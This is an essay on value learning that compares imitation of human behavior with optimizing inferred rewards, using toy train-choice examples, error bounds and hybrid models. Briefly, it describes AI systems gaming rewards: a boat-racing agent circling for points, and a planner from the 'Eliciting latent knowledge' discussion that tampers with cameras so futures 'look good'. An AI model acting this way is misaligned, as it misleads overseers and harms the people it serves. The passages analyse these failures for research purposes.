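Imagining a more reflective version of the person might remove many mistakes. Whether the machine needs to rank plans depends on what it predicts about her. If it predicts what she would do with her own options, it models a more careful version of her. If it instead generates ten thousand plans that she could never have thought of and picks the one it predicts she would approve of most after reflection, it is optimizing her predicted approval as a reward.

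A machine could also imitate a careful person thinking for a thousand years, or a large team working very fast. It would then have abilities that no actual person has, without anyone needing to write down or extract a reward. This seems to be the strongest argument for imitation. The imitated people would still rank outcomes when they compared plans, and we would be relying on the model to predict those comparisons correctly in situations that no real person has been in.

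The other way to go beyond imitation is to combine it with search. In the simplest version, a machine draws several actions from the behavior model and keeps the best one. Suppose it draws five trains on an ordinary morning, as in the table's first row. At least one is the right train 99.8 percent of the time, so if the machine can recognize the right one, the woman is almost never late. If it has no way to rank the trains, it can take a majority vote, which is right 84 percent of the time. When a sign is misleading, as in the second row, each draw is right only 10 percent of the time. At least one of the five is then right 41 percent of the time, but a majority vote is right less than 1 percent of the time.

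Prompting and fine-tuning can improve what an imitating language model writes, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, similarly claims that only reward models let us optimize its answers while it is in use, for example by filtering out bad ones. This claim is slightly too strong, since a majority vote can also improve answers, but a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. When chess researchers add search to an imitating network, the rules of the game determine which positions are won, but most human decisions have no such rule.

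The search can also use a model of the whole world, not only of people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions leading to futures that "look good to us". The ranking of futures comes from the judgment that they look good, not from the predictions. It can be badly wrong even if every prediction is correct, because some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening.

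### When optimizing makes things worse

The camera example leads to the most serious objection. An imitator with a flawed model of people will behave like a slightly odd person. A machine that optimizes a flawed reward will look for the actions that the reward overrates most, so it may do more harm than the imitator.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention a machine that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximizing its score. Instead of finishing the course, it collected points by crashing around in circles. Rewards recovered from language models have a similar flaw. Li, Vu and colleagues point out that maximizing a response's total log probability favors short responses, because each additional token can only lower the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total of −6.9, while a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total of −10.5, so the shorter response scores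 higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. To prevent this, they subtract the log probabilities that the model gave halfway through its training.

They also derive a condition under which optimizing an imperfect reward is safe. If a response has up to H tokens and the inferred reward for a token is never off by more than ε, then

true improvement ≥ improvement in inferred reward − 2Hε.

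If a text has 100 tokens and the inferred reward is off by at most 0.01 per token, it has to rise by more than 2 before we can be sure the true reward has risen at all. This bound depends on the largest error on any text, including text that nobody would normally write, so a good average score on held-out human text doesn't show that the bound holds.

Measured error rates suggest that the concern is justified. In the test by Li, Xu and colleagues, the four purpose-trained reward models picked the better response in only 38 to 56 percent of the hard cases, and the extracted reward did so in 49 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. An agent that optimizes a badly inferred reward can miss out on most of the available reward. The simulated agent of Shah and colleagues earned less than 3 percent of the maximum.

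Optimizing an inferred reward can turn a small error into a large loss. Suppose a machine picks the option with the highest inferred reward from n options. The true values of ordinary options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the inferred reward adds an independent error of the same size. One option in a thousand is a disaster with a true value of −100, but its inferred reward is 10 because people never choose such options, so the data contains almost no information about them.

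| Options compared | Average inferred reward of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | −7.9 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −62.4 |

As the machine compares more options, the estimated value of its choice rises but the true value falls. Imitating a person who picks the better of two ordinary options would yield a true value of 0.56 on average, however many options there were. Without the disasters, optimization would have been worthwhile despite the errors, since the true value would have risen from 1.1 with ten options to 2.3 with a thousand.

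Value learning needs a ranking of outcomes, but that doesn't necessarily mean a machine should optimize whatever ranking it has. If the inferred reward is poor enough, copying people is better than optimizing it.

Developers of language models usually compromise between imitating people and maximizing a reward. They start with a model trained to imitate people, then train it to maximize the reward minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from that starting model. Jacob and colleagues used the same formula to model Diplomacy players, with the value of winning as the reward, but language model developers use it to limit how far the model departs from human behavior.

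How well this works depends on λ. Suppose people take a disastrous option once in a million times and otherwise take an ordinary one, and the inferred reward is 10 for the disastrous option and 2 for the ordinary one. The machine then chooses the disastrous option 0.3 percent of the time with λ = 1 and 90 percent of the time with λ = 0.5. A large λ is therefore safer, but it also preserves people's mistakes. On mornings with a misleading sign, a machine given the woman's true reward would still put her on the wrong train 77 percent of the time with λ = 1. This is because the penalty depends only on how often people choose an option, not on whether they avoid it for good reason or by mistake.

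### Keeping behavior and reward apart

A hybrid model can use the same formula for prediction and drop part of it for advice. It predicts actions with

π(a|s) ∝ τ(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)),

where the behavior term τ stands for habits, defaults and misleading signs, and Q comes from an inferred reward. When the machine acts for someone, it ignores τ and optimizes only the reward. A model like this could match a black-box model's held-out log-likelihood and still provide a ranking of outcomes.

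In the table's second row, this works if we set β = 1 and make the reward for being on time 2.20 higher than the reward for being late. The behavior term favors neither train on most mornings, but when a sign is misleading, it favors the wrong one by 81 to 1. The hybrid then predicts the true 90 and 10 percent, so the gap is zero, and optimizing its reward gets the woman to work on time every day.

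But other versions predict her behavior just as well:

| Reward advantage of being on time | Behavior term on most mornings | Behavior term when a sign is misleading | If the machine optimizes only the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | Neutral | 81 to 1 for the wrong train | She is always on time |
| 0 | 9 to 1 for the right train | 9 to 1 for the wrong train | It has no reason to prefer either train |
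| −2.20 | 81 to 1 for the right train | Neutral | She is always late |

We could choose the version with the smallest behavior term. Averaged over all mornings, the term's effect on the log-odds is 1.10 in the first row, 2.20 in the second and 3.30 in the third, so we would choose the first, which is the sensible version. This works because the woman is usually right. Using this rule means assuming that people act on their values most of the time, so for someone like Bob, who smokes every day, we would count smoking as a value.

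*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a way to state such assumptions openly. It distinguishes *descriptive* models, which capture the decisions people actually make, from *normative* models, which specify the best decisions. A behavior model is purely descriptive. In the paper's framework, researchers fix a decision model's normative parameters in advance and estimate its descriptive parameters from behavior.

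Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward and fixes everything else, usually by assuming that people are close to optimal. Jarrett and colleagues point out that if we already know what a decision should achieve, we can instead fix the reward and estimate how the person falls short of it. One of their models has separate parameters for how flexibly someone departs from a default (such as a clinical guideline), how optimistic their beliefs are, and how readily they adapt to surprising evidence. Like the hybrid, it makes the probability of an action proportional to a default probability times an exponentiated value.

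Jarrett and colleagues claim only that a doctor behaves *as if* they had these parameter values, not that the parameters describe what happens in the doctor's brain. Researchers choose which parameters to fix according to the question they want to answer. That is reasonable for comparing doctors with one another, but it isn't enough for a machine that acts on the result, because the choice of which parameters to fix and which to estimate determines which behavior the machine will try to correct.

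For example, a doctor might order more tests than the guidelines recommend. If we fix the reward as the patient's health minus the cost of the tests, we may infer that the doctor is too pessimistic about the patient's condition. If we instead assume the doctor's beliefs are accurate and estimate the reward, we may infer that the doctor gives certainty more weight than the guidelines do. Both models might predict every test the doctor orders, but only a machine using the first model's reward would order fewer tests than the doctor.

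Armstrong and Mindermann relate this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. We can get some evidence by asking the doctor about the extra tests, or by showing the doctor accurate figures on how often such patients are ill. If the doctor still orders the tests, someone has to decide whether that caution is a value the machine should serve or a habit it should ignore.
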